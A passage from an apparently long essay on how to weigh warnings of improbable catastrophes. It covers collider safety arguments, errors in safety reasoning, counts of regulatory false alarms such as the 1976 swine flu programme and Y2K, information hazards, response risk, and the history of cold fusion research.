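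In 2005, the cosmologist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a deeper problem. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Even if such disasters were common, the few remaining observers would all be on planets that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using a model of when planets formed, and put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year. This was reassuring, but RHIC had already been running for five years on the basis of a flawed safety argument.

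Attention then turned to microscopic black holes, which physicists generally assumed would evaporate at once, as Stephen Hawking had predicted. But some physicists also proposed using colliders to test Hawking's prediction, and critics asked why the Earth's safety should depend on a theory that still needed testing.

Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this in 2008. They first argued that rapid evaporation follows from several physical theories, not only Hawking's. They then supposed that all these theories were wrong and that the black holes were stable. Cosmic rays would also have made such black holes, and any with an electric charge would have dragged on the atoms they passed and stopped inside the Earth. If these were dangerous, the Earth should already have been destroyed. Only black holes that could shed their charge without evaporating would be dangerous, and known physics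 makes that combination very unlikely.

Finally, they supposed that even this unlikely combination occurs, and considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole that would fly straight through the Earth. If black holes could consume the Earth quickly, they could do the same to these stars, and cosmic rays would have made enough black holes to destroy the stars long before the stars reached their observed ages. If the black holes grew too slowly for that, they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last. Tegmark and Bostrom's worry applies much less here, because people on Earth would survive the loss of a distant white dwarf and could notice that such stars were missing.

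### How reliable is a safety argument?

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk, but they gave no probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. A risk that small would be safe to ignore, but the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is much larger than that.

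*Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, sets out how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the probability would be 1 in 100,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under 1 in a billion to the overall probability, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10 in a billion. The total is about 11 in a billion, eleven times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the report's estimate had been 1 in a trillion, or zero, the total would still be about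 10 in a billion.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. By one statistical estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers never need retracting. The 1999 argument about strange matter had around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the argument was meant to bound.

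The mistake can be in the theory, in the model that applies it or in the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is the most uncomfortable example, since the designers worked at Los Alamos and knew how much was at stake. They left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. LA-602 also left out a reaction, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Wiescher and Langanke note that nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of this carbon in the atmosphere by the 1960s. That omission didn't affect the conclusion about ignition,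 but the physicists couldn't have known in advance that whatever they had missed would be harmless.

Estimates can also go wrong when nobody has made an obvious error. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza could start a global pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, yet they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

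A physicist could reply that a flaw in a safety argument is not itself evidence of danger. A mistake in an engineer's proof that a bridge will stand does not weaken the bridge. If the argument fails, people are left with the probability they would have assigned without it, which may be very low for a far-fetched danger. In the invented case, if the probability of the danger given a flaw were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100,000, the total would be about 2 in a billion. If it were 1 in 10, the total would be 1 in 10,000. The result therefore depends heavily on P(X|not A), the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

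Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg admit this but think it counts against the LHC's safety case. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at risk, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They say that assuming such a low figure without further argument is overly bold.

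They seem too pessimistic here. For the LHC to destroy the Earth, black holes would have to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly, yet somehow leave dense stars intact. An arithmetic mistake in a safety paper would not make any of this more likely. A figure far below 0.15% is reasonable for most flaws, but not all. If physicists discovered that they had misunderstood gravity, they could no longer rely on the theory that made the disaster look impossible, and that would be a good reason to worry more.

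The best way to reduce the problem is to find a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Suppose the invented report contains two arguments, each sufficient alone and each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If they are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million, and the total risk falls to about 1% above the stated 1 in a billion. If they share an assumption, so that the second fails one time in ten when the first does, the total risk is about twice the stated figure. Giddings and Mangano's paper is persuasive because its evidence from dense stars still counts if Hawking was wrong.

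### When to close a case

Few scenarios justify as much work as physicists put into these two, so researchers first need to screen most of them with less effort. But when a danger is serious enough to need a proper answer, these are reasonable conditions for ruling it out.

1. Someone has stated the mechanism. Physicists could test Teller's worry because he named the reaction. A critic who can't say which step fails has shown only that the danger sounds unlikely.
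2. There is a bound from nature. The same conditions, or harsher ones, occur somewhere without the disaster, and they match in the respects that matter. The fast products of cosmic rays show how easy it is to overlook a difference. Nature has no known mirror bacteria and no machines more capable than people, so researchers may be unable to meet this condition for those dangers and will have to rely more on the others.
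3. At least two independent arguments support the conclusion. Two calculations from the same theory protect against slips in arithmetic, but not against a mistake in the theory.
4. Outsiders have checked the work. *Probing the Improbable* suggests that one team should try to assess the risk objectively while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other in turn. Secrecy makes this harder. LA-602 remained classified until 1979, so when Dudley raised the alarm in 1975 he couldn't check its calculations.
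5. The people who close the case have said what would reopen it. The physicists behind LA-602 named much larger bombs as a reason for concern, and others took new measurements when such bombs became possible. For colliders, the equivalent would be a machine that creates conditions cosmic rays do not, or evidence that microscopic black holes last longer than anyone expected.

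## How often are warnings false, and what do false alarms cost?

Nobody knows how often warnings about far-fetched dangers are false, because nobody has kept a list of them. People remember Leo Szilard and the chemists who worried about spray cans because events proved them right. People soon forget most mistaken warnings, though a few are famous, such as the biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s.

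Suppose a historian finds 20 warnings that experts laughed at and that turned out to be right. If experts laughed at 40 warnings over the same period, half of them were right, and it would be reckless to ignore the next one. If they laughed at 20,000, only one in 1,000 was right. The 20 correct warnings would look the same in both cases, so the historian also has to count the wrong ones to find the base rate, the share of such scenarios that are real dangers. In the invented example, a single ordinary study is worth doing only if the base rate is above 1 in 450, so one in 1,000 would be too low to justify it.

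No one has collected the warnings about far-fetched technological dangers that proved false. But critics of regulation have listed health and environmental alarms that they consider false, and other researchers have checked those lists.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The best attempt to count false alarms is by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases where someone claimed that regulators had overreacted. They found 88, most of them from a handful of books and other sources critical of regulation, and judged that only four were real false positives.

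*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner published by the European Environment Agency (EEA) in 2013, counts a case as a false alarm only if authorities imposed measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the activity did not pose that risk. The chapter lists a verdict on each case, and the totals are as follows.

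| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Ozone depletion |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| People raised an alarm but regulators did not act | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

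One of the four false positives was the warning label that saccharin carried in the United States because it causes bladder cancer in rats, by a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. The other three were the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, American regulators' long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease came back as badly as the year before.

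The EEA had reason to want this count, because its 2001 volume of case studies on neglected warnings contained only false negatives. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. In the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner used the four-in-88 result to argue that fear of false positives is "misplaced" and should not stop regulators from taking warranted precautions.

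The result shows that people who complain about false alarms are often wrong or premature. Their lists included ozone depletion, dioxin, and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. But the 88 cases are accusations of overreaction, drawn from an unknown number of warnings or regulations, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings are false. The result also doesn't show that false negatives are more common, since the EEA chose the cases in its 2001 volume as examples and did not try to count them all.

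The classification is also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called the count an excellent idea but objected that the researchers had labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, he said they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. The classification can also depend on how a warning is worded, as with acid rain. An American government programme found damage to some sensitive high-altitude forests but reported that most forests were not known to be suffering. Hansen and Tickner reasonably count this as a real risk, but someone who had complained only that the warnings were exaggerated might still feel vindicated.

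If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on all 16, the number of false positives would rise from four to 20. Some of the cases already look more likely to be harmless. In 2024, for example, a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer.

The definition leaves out some costly false alarms. In 1998 a *Lancet* paper by Andrew Wakefield and his co-authors, based on 12 children, suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated, and large studies later found no link. No regulator restricted the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classify the case as an alarm without regulation, even though the false warning left some children unprotected.

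The biggest limitation of Hansen and Tickner's count, when applied to a wide net, is that regulated hazards usually have evidence behind them already. Saccharin, for example, had caused cancer in rats before it carried a warning label. Hansen and Tickner point out that courts, cost-benefit rules and the threat of legal challenges make it hard for agencies to act on weak evidence. This may be why they found so few false positives, but it also makes their count of little use for judging scenarios that have not met a similar standard of evidence. They also left out fruitless inquiries, because they did not treat a decision to study a risk as regulation.

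### The epidemic that never came

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a new strain of flu, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. As far as experts knew, no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and they expected this one to return the following winter. In March, President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. He later said, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

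The $135 million vaccination programme was a reasonable gamble. According to figures in Hansen and Tickner, the 1968 flu pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion, and the 1957 pandemic was worse. If vaccination could prevent half the cost of another 1968, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7%. Hansen and Tickner say that even with hindsight the decision wasn't obviously wrong.

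How officials made the decision is harder to defend. One member of the advisory committee suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought it would then take too long to distribute. He had some reason to worry, because in 1957 the flu had arrived early and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. But the committee never discussed the idea properly, and new evidence soon strengthened the case for waiting. British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four became even mildly ill. A study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. Officials reconsidered the programme but went ahead with it.

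About 40 million people had been vaccinated when reports arrived of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves. By mid-December there were 107 reported cases, including six deaths. The syndrome affected between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. At those rates, 40 million people would have 200 to 400 cases if vaccinated and fewer than 40 if not. Officials suspended the programme, and the pandemic did not occur.

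More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The federal government had spent about $100 million on the programme and state and local agencies about $24 million, and compensation and legal costs probably added another $100 million. If officials had known this in advance, the break-even probability calculated above would have been about 11% instead of 7%, even without counting the deaths. The total cost of a false alarm can easily exceed the cost of the measures its supporters planned.

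The damage to public trust is harder to measure. The press accused officials of incompetence, and people often blame the affair for later distrust of vaccines. That is plausible, but Americans were losing confidence in their government anyway after Vietnam and Watergate. The programme also had benefits, as it left behind a national system for monitoring disease and doctors learned much more about Guillain-Barré syndrome.

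Hansen and Tickner claim that more research could not have prevented any of the four false positives. This seems too strong for swine flu. Research was already suggesting that the virus was mild, and a government could have stored the vaccine while it waited for more research. The stockpile would still have cost a lot of money, but nobody would have suffered side effects from unused vaccine.

### The computers that kept working

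People still disagree about whether the year 2000 problem was a false alarm. Programmers had often stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power stations and other essential services could fail, but very little went wrong when the year 2000 began. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide.

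The Y2K bug was real. At a hospital in Sheffield, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. American intelligence agencies temporarily could not process data from some spy satellites. Programmers had repaired many other faults beforehand, and some of those would have caused trouble.

Sceptics reply that places that prepared much less for Y2K did almost as well. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was unnecessary. He pointed to countries such as Italy, and to small businesses and schools, that had done little and should have suffered badly if the danger had been as great as people said. He thought many organisations could have waited for non-essential systems to fail and then repaired them.

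This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but not against all the spending. A school in Italy used software that large companies elsewhere had already corrected, and it could close for a day if its computers failed, but a bank couldn't safely wait to see whether its records survived. The first few billion dollars, spent on systems people could not do without, may have been an excellent investment, though the last few billion went on checking equipment that hardly mattered.

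Asking whether the year 2000 problem was a false alarm confuses a real programming fault with an unlikely collapse of civilisation. A better test would compare similar organisations that spent different amounts on preparation. This would be difficult for a danger such as an engineered pandemic, because one careless laboratory could harm everyone and there would be no unprepared group to compare.

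### Do people stop listening?

False alarms may also make people ignore the next warning. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. Other things being equal, where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, a tornado could be expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

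They found that warning people earlier and sending fewer false alarms had effects of about the same size on casualties. The National Weather Service therefore could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms. It could do better only by improving its forecasts, as signal detection theory predicts for a service that already uses the best cutoff for issuing warnings.

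Simmons and Sutter measured casualties rather than beliefs, and places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their model did not capture. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) avoids this problem with an experiment. Over a series of nights, participants decided whether to salt a town's roads after seeing a temperature forecast and advice from a computer. They paid a large penalty for leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night. Some groups received more false alarms than others.

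People who received more false alarms were less likely to follow the advice, an effect that PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) describes as significant but moderate among 354 participants. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference. Telling people the probability of freezing helped more, improving both their trust in the advice and their decisions.

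Survey evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to warnings. In one survey, people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to respond to tornado warnings, although they did not realise that their counties had more. A later set of surveys, covering over 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States, found no link between a county's false-alarm rate and whether people took shelter. Many thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. In 1996, two hurricanes prompted evacuations in South Carolina and then came ashore further north. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false alarm had little effect on whether people left the second time.

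The difference may be partly because participants in the experiment learned immediately whether each piece of advice had been wrong. In real life, someone may hear that a tornado passed 20 miles away and think the warning was sensible. People also disagree about what counts as a false alarm. The effect probably exists in some conditions, but it isn't universal.

Officials can do harm by assuming that the public will tire of warnings. *'Deaf Ears'* (Mackie, 2016) describes how emergency agencies may delay flood and bushfire warnings or play down the danger because of this worry. An agency that does this to protect its credibility may end up with a false negative.

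A quarter of tornado warnings come true, which reminds people that forecasters know something. An accurate warning of human extinction can't restore credibility in this way, because either people prevent the disaster or nobody survives to see that the warning was right. Every past extinction warning will therefore seem false to somebody. This is a good reason for researchers to give probabilities, which LeClerc and Joslyn's participants preferred in practice. A century without disaster would not disprove an estimate that the chance was 2%, though researchers may need to remind their audience of this.

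### Warnings that give people ideas

Even an accurate warning can do harm if it reaches someone who wants to cause the disaster. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that his side had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Those enemies had been giving warnings to prevent an attack. The journalist Alan Cullison found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

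Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, either because the information causes harm directly or because it helps someone cause harm. Bostrom uses "attention hazard" for cases where the facts are already public and the harm comes from pointing out which of them matter. A list of neglected ways to destroy civilisation, ranked by how likely they are to work, would be an example.

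Biologists have faced this problem in practice. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic. An American advisory board asked them to leave out important details, then reversed its decision, unanimously for one paper and by a majority vote for the other. Journals published both in 2012. The argument by then concerned information that already existed. Gregory Lewis and colleagues, who discuss the case in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019), recommend considering such hazards before research begins and asking whether the results would help defenders more than attackers.

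Keeping results secret also has drawbacks. In 2013 researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. Government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the toxin. Withholding the sequence had made it harder for others to discover that the alarm was false.

A wide net makes the problem worse because more people have to make these decisions. Suppose ten researchers independently discover the same dangerous fact, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it's safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Researchers can reduce it by agreeing to consult each other first, but someone who hasn't heard of the agreement won't follow it.

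Information hazards arise mostly from studying real dangers, because nobody can carry out a catastrophe that is physically impossible, however many articles describe it. They therefore add little to the drawbacks of a fruitless inquiry, but they reduce the value of a successful one. The effect is largest for dangers that a small group could cause deliberately. Astronomers can publish as much as they like about asteroids, because publishing doesn't make an impact more likely.

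### When the response does the damage

Fear of a catastrophe can lead governments to take measures that are worse than doing nothing. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call this danger "response risk". They argue that the worst thing research on human extinction could do is make catastrophe more likely, rather than waste money on imaginary dangers.

Cremer and Kemp worry most about emergency powers. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001, and its provisions underpinned much of the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack led Americans to give the president sole power to launch their nuclear weapons. It also justified much military secrecy, which Cremer and Kemp doubt did much to stop the weapons from spreading. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died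 where governments had wider emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Fear of extinction could be used to justify far broader powers than fear of an ordinary disaster.

Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the idea that some future technology will by default devastate civilisation. He discusses a system in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and officials could send police to stop anyone who seemed to be preparing a disaster. Cremer and Kemp warn that would-be autocrats could use such proposals. Bostrom says the system might be necessary if the hypothesis were true and acknowledges that it could lead to tyranny, but a government looking for an excuse may leave out those caveats.

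Most of Cremer and Kemp's examples involve real dangers. Terrorists had attacked the United States, and the Soviet Union did have nuclear weapons. A correct warning can therefore lead to a bad response, just as a false one can. A bad response to a false alarm is worse because it has no benefit to offset the harm.

Two wars provide clearer examples of false alarms. The United States pursued an atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one. By the time Allied investigators reached German laboratories and confirmed how far behind the Germans were, the American bomb was nearly finished. In 2003 the American and British governments justified the invasion of Iraq mainly by claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors found no stockpiles, and the war and its aftermath killed well over 100,000 people. Historians still argue about the governments' motives, but the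 warning made it much easier to win support for the war.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate on proposed measures before governments adopt them, and want researchers to be open about their assumptions. The swine flu episode offers some support for this. Congress approved Ford's request with little debate, and some of the scientists he consulted thought he had already made up his mind. A more open discussion might have included the stockpile. It is less clear how public deliberation would work for a danger that people cannot safely describe in public or that leaves no time for discussion.

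### What study costs by itself

In *The Black Hole Challenge* (2019), the philosopher Christian Munthe separates the costs of studying a danger from those of acting on it. His "price of precaution" includes direct costs, such as researchers' salaries; indirect costs, such as accidents during experiments; and opportunity costs, the benefits people miss while they wait. He gives the example of a new agricultural biotechnology that would reduce pesticide use but might harm the environment. If farmers have to wait for a long study, they keep spraying in the meantime.

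All three costs can arise even if nobody raises an alarm. For most far-fetched scenarios the direct cost is small, though the money could be used for other research. The indirect cost is close to zero for a team that works with equations, as the physicists did when they asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but it can be very large for a team that creates a virus to find out whether it is dangerous. Because a cheap study can still do harm, funders should ask how researchers plan to answer the question as well as how much they will charge.

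If people can use a technology while researchers study it, the opportunity cost of the study is only the value of the other work the researchers could have done. Funders should judge a study by the threshold for action if it comes with a temporary ban on the technology. Munthe points out in *The Price of Precaution* that such a ban may itself be dangerous, because people may need medical technology, geoengineering or AI to deal with other extreme risks.

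| Cost | Fruitless inquiry | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Money and researchers' time | Yes | Yes |
| Accidents during research | Only if the experiments are dangerous | The same |
| Delay to a useful technology | Only if people must wait for the results | Often |
| Side effects of protective measures | No | Yes, as with the swine flu vaccine |
| People ignoring later warnings | Unlikely if few people hear of it | Possible, but the evidence is mixed |
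| Emergency powers or war | No | Possible, and the worst of these costs |

The founders of CSER were therefore mostly right that little is lost when an inquiry finds nothing, as long as the experiments are safe and nobody has to wait for the results. But an investigation can lead people to take unnecessary action, and Hansen and Tickner note that some analysts would then count a high-profile one as a false positive. When a famous university announces that it is looking into a danger, newspapers may report that the danger is real. Researchers can avoid some of this by starting quietly and saying clearly that they expect most scenarios to come to nothing.

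## Does science dismiss unconventional claims too early?

Scientists sometimes dismiss unconventional claims too early, but nobody knows how often, and most of the evidence concerns possible discoveries rather than warnings of danger. The case for a wide net depends on the premise that scientific culture makes it too hard for such claims to get attention, and a few famous mistakes aren't enough to show that.

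### Doubt and reputation traps

Some resistance to new ideas is useful. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists get a great deal done because they take their field's main theory for granted. A chemist who gets a reading that the theory rules out usually suspects the instrument, and is usually right. If chemists rethought their theory after every such reading, they would never make the detailed measurements that can eventually expose a real fault in it.

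In 2011, physicists working on OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that subatomic particles called neutrinos had travelled slightly faster than light. Most physicists doubted the result because it contradicted Einstein's theory of relativity, but they checked it anyway. Within months the team found a badly connected optical cable, and other groups that measured the neutrinos' speed found nothing unusual. Two of the experiment's leaders resigned, but nobody lost standing for checking the claim.

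In a reputation trap, people lose standing just for checking a claim. Messinger and colleagues give the example of Rob Duncan, a physicist at the University of Missouri. In 2009 the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked him to inspect a laboratory in Israel that claimed to get unexplained heat from cold fusion. Duncan had assumed the subject was dead. After two days in the laboratory and some calculations of his own, he said on air that the heat seemed real. An angry professor from a leading university then refused to go through the data with him and lumped him in with the charlatans. The professor may have been right to doubt the heat. But if scientists risk their reputations by examining a claim, outsiders can infer very little from their silence about it.

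Price thinks such a trap sustains itself. Scientists regard cold fusion as pseudoscience because other laboratories failed to repeat the original experiment in 1989, so they ignore new results that could correct that judgment.

A trap can also damage the research of people inside it. David Goodstein, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) with friends on both sides of the dispute, described the state of cold fusion research in a 1994 essay. Refereed journals almost never published papers in the field, so the work did not get the usual criticism. The researchers also avoided criticising each other, for fear of helping their opponents, and crackpots flourished. An outsider who looked into the field would have found plenty of poor work and had good reason to be doubtful. It is hard to tell how much of the poor work was due to a bad idea and how much to the isolation.

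### The rise and fall of cold fusion

On 23 March 1989 two electrochemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, and deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen it contains, had soaked into a palladium electrode. Their cell gave off more heat than they could explain by chemistry, so they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. They were afraid that a rival at a nearby university, who was working on something similar, would publish first.

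Physicists had strong objections. Deuterium nuclei repel each other, so they normally fuse at a useful rate only at many millions of degrees. Palladium doesn't obviously help, because the nuclei sit further apart in the metal than in a molecule of deuterium gas. About half of ordinary fusion reactions between deuterium nuclei also release a neutron. A cell that made one watt of heat this way would emit nearly a trillion neutrons a second, a deadly dose for anyone who stayed beside it, yet Fleischmann and Pons were in good health. Their claim therefore required an unknown process that could overcome the repulsion and then release the energy as heat with hardly any radiation.

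Price replies that nuclei certainly contain the energy, and that he knows of no conclusive argument against a hidden way of releasing it. Julian Schwinger, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on quantum theory, spent some of his last years looking for such a way. He said he was asking only whether any mechanism could do what Fleischmann and Pons claimed, not whether they were right. He was pursuing the idea without accepting it, but when he submitted a paper in August 1989, the reviewers complained that he had not proved his assumptions. After the American Physical Society's journal rejected the paper, he resigned from the society.

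By then most physicists had made up their minds. On 1 May, only five weeks after the announcement, two Caltech scientists had presented a damaging critique at a meeting in Baltimore. One of them, Nathan Lewis, argued that hot spots in the liquid could have distorted the heat measurements, that the cell might have been storing chemical energy and releasing it later, and that there were too few control experiments. Many laboratories had also tried the experiment and failed to reproduce the result.

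Defenders say these failures prove little, and they are partly right. Fleischmann and Pons had published only a short paper, which didn't fully explain how to prepare the palladium, so other laboratories had to improvise. They also said that only 10% to 20% of their own electrodes produced extra heat. Peter Hagelstein, a cold fusion researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has pointed out that a well-known failure there involved a single electrode. If 15% of electrodes work, a laboratory that tests one has an 85% chance of seeing no extra heat even if the effect is real. It would have to test 19 for a 95% chance of at least one success.

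This defence gets weaker as failures accumulate. If 15% of properly prepared electrodes work, the chance that 100 would all fail is less than one in ten million. Supporters can then say only that the electrodes weren't properly prepared. Norman Ramsey, who co-chaired the US Department of Energy's 1989 review, recognised that as long as nobody knew why some cells worked, people could explain away any good experiment that found nothing. One group even used Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment and found no sign of fusion.

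Michael McKubre, a prominent cold fusion researcher, complained in 2008 that only one team had ever tried to copy the original experiment exactly. That team reported in 1996 that it had succeeded, with up to 5% extra heat below 70°C and up to 150% at boiling point. The biggest effect appeared in boiling cells, whose heat is particularly hard to measure because they lose energy in vapour and spray.

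### What the official reviews found

The Department of Energy's panel visited laboratories, held five public meetings and reported in November 1989. It found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would become a useful source of energy, and said that the claims would require "an entirely new nuclear process". It advised against special funding or research centres. But it was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments, and suggested that laboratories exchange materials and measure the heat in more than one way. Ramsey had threatened to resign unless the report admitted that nobody could yet prove or disprove every claim.

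The department asked 18 reviewers to look at the evidence again in 2004. Although many scientists treated the subject as a joke, a third of the reviewers were at least somewhat convinced by the evidence for nuclear reactions, one of them completely. The other two-thirds were not convinced, and the department said the conclusions were much the same as in 1989. Nearly all the reviewers agreed that funders should consider well-designed proposals to find out whether the effect was real. Researchers in the field complain that money was as hard to get afterwards as before.

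Google began a confidential cold fusion programme in 2015 and spent about $10 million on roughly a dozen projects involving some 30 researchers. The researchers reported in *Nature* in 2019 that they had found no extra heat and no other evidence of the effect claimed in 1989. They added that they had not managed to create the conditions in which supporters most expected to see it. In 1993, for example, some groups had said that heat nearly always appeared once the palladium held more than about 0.85 deuterium atoms per metal atom, a level that is very hard to reach.

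In August 2025 several of the same researchers published *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target* in *Nature*. Kuo-Yi Chen, Curtis Berlinguette and colleagues fired fast deuterium ions at a piece of palladium, an established way to cause a small amount of fusion. They then used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium into the metal from the other side. The fusion rate, which they measured by counting neutrons, rose by about 15%, probably because the ions had more deuterium to hit. So chemistry can affect how often fusion occurs in a metal target. But a high voltage accelerated the ions, and the apparatus used about 15 watts to produce roughly a billionth of a watt from fusion. The experiment did not reproduce the heat that Fleischmann and Pons had reported, or show that nuclei can fuse in palladium without being accelerated first.

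Google's search found no cold fusion, but it made the subject more respectable. The European Union gave nearly €10 million to two research projects that began in 2020, and one project's description mentioned Google's work. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that the *Nature* paper had prompted his group's research. ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for early-stage technology, then committed about $10 million to eight projects. It told researchers to concentrate on detecting radiation, because physicists find radiation more convincing than a small amount of unexplained heat. When it planned the programme in 2021, ARPA-E noted that after more than 30 years there was still no widely accepted experiment that anyone could repeat on demand.

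### Did the reviewers ask the wrong question?

In January 2026 Messinger and colleagues accused the 1989 panel of answering the easier of two questions. The panel had looked for convincing evidence that cold fusion was real and found none. They argue that because a source of cheap, clean energy would be so valuable, the panel should have looked for convincing evidence that there was nothing of interest. They compare this to the difference between finding no proof that a defendant is innocent and finding proof of guilt. They think the 2004 reviewers made the same mistake.

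They are right that a lack of convincing evidence did not by itself justify closing the subject, but their own test is too demanding. A funder who had to keep supporting every valuable possibility until someone disproved it would soon run out of money. Funders should instead ask whether the effect is likely enough, and the next experiment good enough, to justify the cost. Suppose cold fusion would be worth $100 billion if it were real, and a $10 million programme had an even chance of detecting it. The programme would be worthwhile if the probability of a real effect was above 1 in 5,000, as long as a mistaken positive result didn't lead people to waste much more.

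Both panels came fairly close to this answer by recommending modest support for good experiments. Their reports are therefore weak evidence that reviewers ignored the stakes, even though neither report discussed them explicitly. The small amount of funding that followed was arguably a greater failure.

The charge of ridicule is stronger. In 1990 David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered in print whether "a little unqualified vituperation" would have ended cold fusion sooner. He held up Lord Kelvin and Ernest Rutherford as models of confident judgment, citing Kelvin's dismissal of geology and Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as moonshine, both of which turned out to be wrong. *Nature* had some reason to be wary, because it had been heavily criticized in 1988 for publishing results that seemed to support homeopathy. But it could have rejected weak papers on cold fusion without encouraging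 anyone to mock the people who wrote them.

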